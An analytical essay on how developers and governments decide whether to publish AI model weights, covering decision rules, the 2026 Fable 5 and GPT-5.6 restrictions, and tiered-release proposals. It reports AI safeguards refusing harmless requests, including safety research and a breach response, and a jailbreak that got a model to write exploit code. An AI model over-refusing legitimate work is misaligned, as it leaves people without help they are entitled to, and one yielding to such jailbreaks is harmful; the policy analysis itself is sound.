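Anderson and Zachary (2022) point out in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* that a disaster the developer can't prevent can also distort the worst-case rule. Suppose the developer adds a third case, in which criminals already have a better model and losses are $500 million with hosting and $499 million with open weights. The rule would then favour publishing the weights because of that $1 million difference.

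Minimax regret avoids that problem. An option's regret is the gap between its result and the best result available in the same case. If few people would misuse the model, hosting earns $50 million and publishing earns $120 million, so hosting has a regret of $70 million. If many would, publishing loses $20 million and hosting earns $30 million, so publishing has a regret of $50 million. The rule is to choose the option with the smallest maximum regret, which here is publishing.

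But minimax regret depends on which options are on the list, including ones nobody would choose. Suppose the developer adds vetted access for security teams, which would bring $10 million if few people would misuse the model and $60 million if many would. The best result in the second case is now $60 million, so the largest regret from publishing rises to $80 million. The largest regret from hosting is still $70 million, and for vetted access it is $110 million. The rule now selects hosting, even though the only change was adding an option that it rejects. Anderson and Zachary warn that people can exploit this to steer a decision. A release committee that uses minimax regret should agree on the list of options before anyone fills in the numbers.

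Manski shows that minimax regret often favours a mixture of options. If the developer could give the weights to 58% of users and host the model for the other 42%, its largest regret would fall to about $29 million. Splitting people this way makes sense for medical treatments, but users who receive weights can pass them on to others. A developer can get some of the same protection by publishing a smaller model and hosting its best one, as OpenAI does.

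### Hosting first to learn more

The developer can also host the model for a year and then decide. Unlike publishing, hosting keeps both choices open, an asymmetry that Tse and colleagues call a defining feature of managing open-weight risk. In the example, a year of hosting followed by a year of open weights brings in $85 million if few people would misuse the model. If many would, and the developer finds this out, it keeps hosting and gets $30 million.

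Economists have studied this kind of choice since the 1970s, often using the example of a forest that a landowner can clear later but can't restore. OECD's *Quasi-option value* defines the value of waiting as the gain from being able to decide with better information. If the two cases are equally likely, publishing now is worth $50 million on average and hosting first is worth $57.5 million, so the chance to wait is worth $7.5 million. The OECD stresses that waiting gains nothing if the uncertainty can't be resolved.

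If many people would misuse the model but the developer doesn't notice during the year of hosting, it will publish anyway. It then gets $15 million from the first year and $20 million from the second, less the $60 million permanent loss, for a total of −$25 million. So the choice depends on one probability, the chance that a year of hosting would reveal widespread misuse if people were inclined to it.

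| Rule | Best choice if hosting would reveal nothing | Chance of noticing needed before hosting first is best |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case | Host for both years | 100% |
| Minimax regret | Publish now | 9% |
| Highest average, if both cases are equally likely | Publish now | 73% |

Under the minimax regret rule, hosting first has a regret of $35 million if few people would misuse the model ($120 million − $85 million). If many would, the regret is $55 million multiplied by the chance of not noticing. Publishing now has a maximum regret of $50 million, so hosting first is better once the chance of not noticing falls below 50 ÷ 55, or about 91%. A developer that follows this rule can therefore justify waiting even with mediocre monitoring. Under the worst-case rule, it would never publish unless its monitoring were perfect.

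The developer can estimate this chance in advance by planting test accounts. Monitoring that misses most misusing accounts may still detect widespread misuse, because there are more accounts to detect. But people who would misuse only a downloaded model won't appear in a host's logs, so good results from planted accounts set an upper limit on how much hosting can reveal about misuse of open weights.

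Economists disagree about whether to wait partly because they make different assumptions about how people learn. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that the dangers of a new technology become clearer with time, even if few people use it. They find that society should adopt the technology gradually because some uses would be irreversible. This holds even for a planner who cares only about average results.

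Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes instead that harms appear only through real use. Suppose using a technology is worth 1 a year, there is a 40% chance that it also causes harm of 3 a year, and next year counts for 90% as much as this year. The first year has an expected value of 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.2. If people can stop once harm appears, the 60% chance of a harmless second year adds 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54, so the total is 0.34 and the technology is worth trying. If everyone adopts it and nobody can stop, the total is −0.2 × 1.9 = −0.38. Gans therefore favours moving early when a step is reversible and more cautiously when it isn't.

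Both assumptions fit part of a release decision. A developer can learn while it waits, by watching what people do with comparable open models from other companies, and it can learn from use by hosting its own model. Gans's argument supports offering hosted access early but not publishing the weights early, because publication can't be reversed.

Waiting also has drawbacks that the example leaves out. Another developer may publish a similar model during the year, which would reduce both the benefit and the marginal risk of releasing this one. The information gained by waiting may also be worth less than it seems. The OECD describes a study of forests in Costa Rica in which the value of waiting mattered much less than working out the ordinary costs and benefits properly. Commey's results also suggest that a developer could learn a lot by asking legitimate users before release how much they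 would gain from having the weights.

A developer that hosts a model before publishing it needs to decide in advance what evidence would stop publication. Commey also suggests naming the events that would reopen a decision, such as a rival's release, a sharp fall in running costs or a failure to deploy promised patches. In the example, if the developer promised a publication date at the start, as Moonshot AI did with Kimi K3, a year of hosting would have a maximum regret of $55 million, which is higher than that of publishing immediately.

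## The release rules developers and governments use

If a developer states in advance what evidence would change its release decisions, outsiders can check its decisions against that standard. In 2026 developers restricted several models and the US government intervened in two releases, but neither published much to help outsiders predict the next decision. The year's rules and proposals differ mainly in the factors they consider: the model's capability, the release format, the friction a misuser would face, and the opportunity for misuse.

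### The restricted releases of 2026

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April and gave it only to selected partners. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*, the company thought the model was too good at finding software flaws for a general release. But it is hard to write a fixed release rule based on capability. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) explains that a hacking ability that is advanced today may later be routine in defensive work, and that defenders can use the same ability to find and patch flaws before anyone exploits them.

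On 9 June Anthropic released a newer model in two versions. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of trusted partners. Fable 5 had much stronger safeguards, and anyone could use it. A rule based only on capability would have treated both versions the same, so Anthropic was relying on making misuse harder. Small AI systems called classifiers check users' requests to Fable 5 and block any that look dangerous, along with many that are probably harmless.

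Three days later the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from both models. Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it cut off every customer. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objects that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

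The cause was a report from researchers at Amazon, who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models could find the same flaws, and that every model the company tested, including the older Claude Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7, could write the same exploit.

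This is a good but limited argument about marginal risk. Anthropic was testing its own product while trying to get it back on sale, and a match on a few known flaws doesn't show what else the technique might have drawn out of a much stronger model. Anthropic says the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos, but that is harder to establish than the match.

In late June, the government let more than 100 US companies and agencies use Mythos 5 again (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. In a statement quoted in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Fox Business), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models. In export control, diversion means a product reaching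 people or uses that the rules forbid, an idea close to opportunity. Lutnick doesn't explain in the quoted statement how the department measured the diversion risks.

Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding. The 99% applies to one technique, so it doesn't measure how much effort someone would need to find another.

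OpenAI's GPT-5.6 went through a similar process without an order. On 26 June OpenAI released it only to a small group of partners, after telling the government which partners were taking part. In the announcement quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, OpenAI said it limited the release because the government asked it to, and mentioned no test result or threshold. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI objected to such a process becoming "the long-term default". On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch.

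### A scale for judging jailbreaks

Anthropic thinks part of the trouble in June was that companies and governments had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. It has started drafting a shared method with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The proposal scores each jailbreak on four criteria.

| Criterion | Low score | High score | Closest term here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Weaker models or common tools can do the same | It greatly speeds up even experts | Marginal risk |
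| Breadth | It works for one narrow task | It works for many kinds of attack | Capability |
| Ease of weaponisation | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try | Friction |
| Discoverability | It takes specialist knowledge to find | Anyone can find it online | Friction |

The combined scale runs from CJS-0 to CJS-4, according to SecurityBrief UK. The Amazon technique would have a low capability gain if Anthropic's account of it is accurate, which would have given the government a reason to wait for more evidence.

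A jailbreak that took an expert weeks to find becomes easy for everyone to find once someone posts it, so a discoverability score is reliable only for the date it was assigned. The scale also doesn't measure how many people would use the jailbreak or what they would do with it. It is mainly useful for hosted models, because people can remove the safeguards from a downloaded model instead of jailbreaking it.

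### The voluntary US testing framework

Ten days before the Commerce Department acted, President Trump had signed an executive order calling for a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models, those at least as capable as the best available. *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts the review period before release at 30 days, down from 90 in an earlier draft. The order states that it doesn't authorise compulsory licensing. Just Security points out that the administration couldn't lawfully have created a licensing system without authority from an existing law or a new act of Congress.

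Critics on the left and right think a licensing system emerged anyway. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the result a de facto licensing system because the action against Anthropic showed other developers what might happen if they refused a request. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, also describes it as preapproval in practice. OpenAI's decision to limit GPT-5.6 two weeks after the Anthropic order fits their reading, although two cases in one month are not many.

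The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August and declined to publish it. In October it was still unclear which models the framework covers or who may read it, according to *The Many Open Questions* by Conner (2026), who also wrote the Center for American Progress article. Keeping the tests secret may be reasonable, because a developer could train its model to pass a published test, but that doesn't justify hiding which models need a review or how long the government has to finish one. Without those details, a developer can't plan a release, and outsiders can't tell whether two similar models were treated the same way.

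### Open weights under American and European rules

The June order worked because Anthropic could switch its models off. If it had published Fable 5's weights on 9 June, the order would have come too late for copies already downloaded. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still help after publication, but only at the right chokepoints. *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) concludes that a series of court rulings has left the US government little room to regulate open-weight models. The government therefore has the most power over developers that keep control of their models, which could give a developer that fears intervention a reason to publish its weights early.

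In November, The Record reported that the Republican chairs of two House committees had proposed barring Chinese open-weight models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models instead. The chairs warned that companies such as Airbnb and DoorDash already use Chinese models and that removing them later would take years. The proposed ban is based mainly on the developer's country. It might protect government contractors from models they have reason to distrust, but it would do little to prevent repurposing, because criminals could still download the weights.

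The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations (Toh and Jain, 2026, *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*). The Act exempts openly licensed models from some documentation duties unless they pose systemic risk. According to Tse and colleagues, providers of models that pose systemic risk must evaluate them, run adversarial tests, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity.

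Developers can follow a voluntary code of practice, completed in July 2025, to show that they comply. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) explains that the code takes into account that open weights are hard for developers to monitor after release. The code encourages developers to focus on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to people who build on the model.

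Under European rules, someone who modifies a model can also become its provider and take on a provider's duties. Tse and colleagues say this happens when the changes significantly affect the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough test, European Commission guidelines from July 2025 suggest asking whether the modification used more than a third as much computing as the original training.

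Few people who repurpose a model would come anywhere near a third. The attack in *Deep Ignorance* was unusually heavy, but it trained on about 300 million tokens, compared with 550 billion for the original model:

300 million ÷ 550 billion = about 0.05%

Removing refusals usually takes even less. The test may suit companies that build substantial new products on open models, but it would miss most people who strip safeguards, many of whom publish anonymously anyway.

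The amount of computing used to train a model is easy to measure before release, which makes it convenient for regulators. But it is only a proxy for capability, and Toh and Jain point out that it becomes less accurate as developers learn to train good models with less computing. It also doesn't measure friction, since two models trained with the same amount of computing could differ greatly in how much work it takes to strip their safeguards or what hardware they need.

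### Proposals for tiered release

Özcan and colleagues want openness to depend on evidence of safety. They were troubled that Anthropic had flagged a potentially high risk of Claude Opus 4 helping with weapons of mass destruction, while DeepSeek published the weights of R1 with few constraints, although R1 scored higher on general benchmarks. They acknowledge that those benchmarks don't measure the same thing as Anthropic's risk tests. So the comparison is weak evidence that R1 was dangerous, but a good reason for developers to use common tests.

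Under the proposal by Özcan and colleagues, most models could stay open. If a model crossed a safety threshold but would be valuable to science, the developer could let only credentialed researchers download it, much as UK Biobank vets the people who use its health data. It could also offer a sandbox, where researchers experiment with the model but never receive the weights. The sandbox is much safer, because vetted researchers can leak a model they download, as happened with the first LLaMA. Özcan and colleagues want government AI safety institutes to lead the work of setting the thresholds and don't set any themselves.

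The framework from Concordia AI and Z.AI goes further towards a usable rule. Tse and colleagues sort models into three zones.

| Zone | Condition | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Green | The risk is broadly acceptable even if someone strips or maliciously fine-tunes the model | Publish the weights |
| Yellow | The risk is tolerable only if developers and hosting sites take precautions | Release in stages, to vetted users or through an API |
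| Red | The model crosses a line set for a particular danger, such as hacking or biological weapons | Suspend or postpone the release |

To place a model in a zone, a developer considers where people will run it, who might misuse it, what it could do after modification, and how well society could absorb the harm. The model crosses a threshold when the first three together outweigh the fourth. These questions cover much of what determines opportunity, but Tse and colleagues ask for a "holistic judgment" rather than a measurement, so two careful developers could put the same model in different zones.

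Their clearest recommendation is to set a lower danger threshold for a given capability if the model's weights are open. They also recommend more evaluation for more capable models. A model that exceeds the best closed models needs the most intensive evaluation and an outside audit, while one well below them needs only simple checks. The developer retests after material changes and periodically reviews whether a series of individually acceptable releases has raised the total risk enough to move the threshold. If a published model later turns out to belong in the red zone, hosting sites and others have to respond.

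Tse and colleagues cite Z.AI's own GLM-5.3 as an example of staged release. Z.AI first had security partners test the model, then widened access through an API, and published the weights after finishing its safety evaluations. The framework doesn't include the evaluation results or the conditions that would have stopped publication. By October, outside testers had used the model to turn published Firefox fixes into working attacks. The staged release may have given defenders some useful time, but the published weights still had this ability.

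Toh and Jain would take the decision away from developers. Their three tiers set who may use a model:

- Tier 1, for learning, covers models of deliberately limited capability. Anyone may download them anonymously.
- Tier 2, for research and development, brings in registration, identity checks and monitoring as capability rises. Some of its models could have open weights.
- Tier 3 covers models at or near the frontier. Only vetted organisations may use them, and nobody may publish the weights.

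An independent body would assign the tier by rating the model on four axes and taking the highest result:

tier = highest of (capability, autonomy, domain, usage and safety)

Suppose a coding model rates Tier 2 for capability, but its developer offers it as an agent that works for long periods with authority to act on outside systems. That level of autonomy puts the model in Tier 3.

The rule is simple to apply and errs towards caution, but it has two weaknesses for open weights. Autonomy depends partly on the software around a model, and anyone who downloads a Tier 2 model can build an agent around it. The rule also doesn't account for substitutes, so a new model would go in Tier 3 even if people could already download five others just as good. Toh and Jain accept that weights will leak and that some developers will publish regardless, so they expect to slow the spread of frontier models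 and make it more expensive, not to stop it.

### The case against holding open models back

AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a guest commentary, argues that governments should allow powerful open models by default and restrict one only if it poses an unacceptable risk that they can't reduce more cheaply in some other way. Besides developers, banks can prevent harm by blocking fraudulent payments, and laboratories that make DNA can do so by screening their orders. The commentary also objects to acting on uncertain forecasts, since experts still disagreed in 2025 about how much AI would help attackers. It concluded that even the best models gave attackers only a negligible advantage.

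That conclusion is out of date for hacking, given what Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3 can do. The principle that restrictions need good evidence has held up better, but it works less well for irreversible decisions. Özcan and colleagues answer that the absence of catastrophic misuse so far isn't evidence of safety, and that people may learn a model was dangerous only after its release. Taken too far, their reply would block every release, because no test can rule out all future harm. The demand for evidence is most reasonable if it applies to both sides. A regulator should name the specific ability it fears, and a developer should show that it has tested a modified copy of the model for that ability.

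A second objection concerns competition. If only closed models reach the frontier, businesses and public agencies will have to rent an essential technology from a few companies on their terms. The rules may also favour those companies, since they can monitor and cut off their users, while an open developer may face liability for what strangers do with its model. The commentary also warns of a "regulatory cliff" where exemptions for cheaper models end. This objection seems strong, and a hosted API doesn't fully answer it. In June, every Fable 5 customer lost access within hours of a letter, whereas nobody could have switched off a downloaded model.

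Restrictions also hinder research. *Model access for third-parties*, a forum post from mid-2026, predicts that public models will lag three to six months behind the best internal ones, and warns that outside safety researchers could fall further behind as AI speeds up research. In the replies, some researchers say safeguards have blocked legitimate work, including safety experiments and reviews of strategy papers. These are anecdotes from a small community, but they are consistent with Anthropic's admission that Fable 5 refuses many harmless requests.

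Vetted access could solve much of this problem, and sometimes does. According to one reply, OpenAI gave the evaluator METR a version of GPT-5.6 without safeguards to test before release. According to another, Apollo Research, also an evaluator, had no version of Fable 5 without its limits on AI research. Defenders face the same uneven treatment. In July, commercial models refused to help Hugging Face respond to a break-in. A developer that restricts a model for safety therefore needs an approval process fast enough for someone under attack. An open-weight model one step behind the frontier is also a useful backup.

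The two sides agree more on procedure than on openness. The AI Frontiers commentary would accept a requirement that frontier developers get an outside evaluation, share the findings with a government institute and document why they chose to release the model. Tse and colleagues ask for much the same from developers of the most capable open models.

### The inputs each rule uses

The table shows the inputs that each rule or proposal openly relies on.

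| Rule or proposal | Capability | Release format | Friction | Opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's limits on Mythos Preview, April | Yes, in hacking | Hosted access only | Through vetting | Not measured |
| Commerce Department order, 12 June | Implied | Not mentioned | A reported jailbreak | Not measured |
| Return of Fable 5, 1 July | Compared with other models | Hosted access only | A stronger classifier | "Diversion risks", with no published measure |
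| First release of GPT-5.6 | Not given as the reason | Hosted access only | Through vetting | Not measured |
| Voluntary US framework | Covers frontier models | Unpublished | Unpublished | Unpublished |
| Jailbreak severity scale | Yes | Assumes hosting | Yes, in two criteria | Not measured |
| EU AI Act | Through training computing | Some relief for open licences | Barely | Not measured |
| House chairs' proposal | No | Open weights | No | No |
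| Özcan and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Partly | Not measured |
| Tse and colleagues | Yes, after modification | Yes | Yes | By judgement |
| Toh and Jain | Yes | Set by the tier | Partly, through tests of safeguards | Not measured |

Nearly every rule uses capability, which developers already know how to test. The rules mostly treat friction as a yes-or-no question, such as whether a jailbreak exists or whether safeguards survive fine-tuning, and almost never measure how much effort or money misuse would take. No rule in the table uses a numerical estimate of opportunity.

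### What a developer should record

An auditor couldn't reconstruct most release decisions from current documentation. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Almost all had a model card, the page where a developer describes its model, and 75% of the 500 included some safety information. But only 21% referred to an acceptable use policy, and many safety sections included a warning about harmful output but no explanation of how anyone had tested for it. More popular models were no better documented. Chae and colleagues propose a separate safety card showing where a model came from, which other models shaped its behaviour and how it performed in safety tests.

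A safety card would help people who use the model, but an auditor also needs to know what the developer believed when it made the release decision. The developer should record these assumptions, date each entry, and give a copy to an outside evaluator before release, so that nobody can change the assumptions afterwards. The public version can leave out entries that would help attackers.

Before release, the developer should record:

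- the access channel, release format, controls and licence, with a hash of the exact weights it tested
- the models and data that shaped this one, including text generated by other models
- the actors and harmful uses it considered, written down before testing began
- the model's results on dangerous tasks, next to those of the best substitutes available that day
- a friction report for each type of actor, including failed attempts to remove the safeguards
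- the range it assumed for opportunity, and the share of misuse it expects to detect
- the benefits it expects, including what researchers and defenders said they would gain
- the options it compared, the rule it used to choose, who decided and who disagreed
- the findings that would delay, stop or reopen the release
- any request from a government, and the reasons the government gave

After release, it should add:

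- each change to the model, its safeguards or the ways people can reach it
- known cases of misuse, with the evidence that this model was involved
- each search for altered copies, including where it looked, what it found and how many planted test copies it missed
- complaints from legitimate users whose requests the safeguards blocked
- new attacks, and the results of the tests it repeated because of them
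- its response to each serious finding, how long that took, and whether the finding met a condition it had set before release
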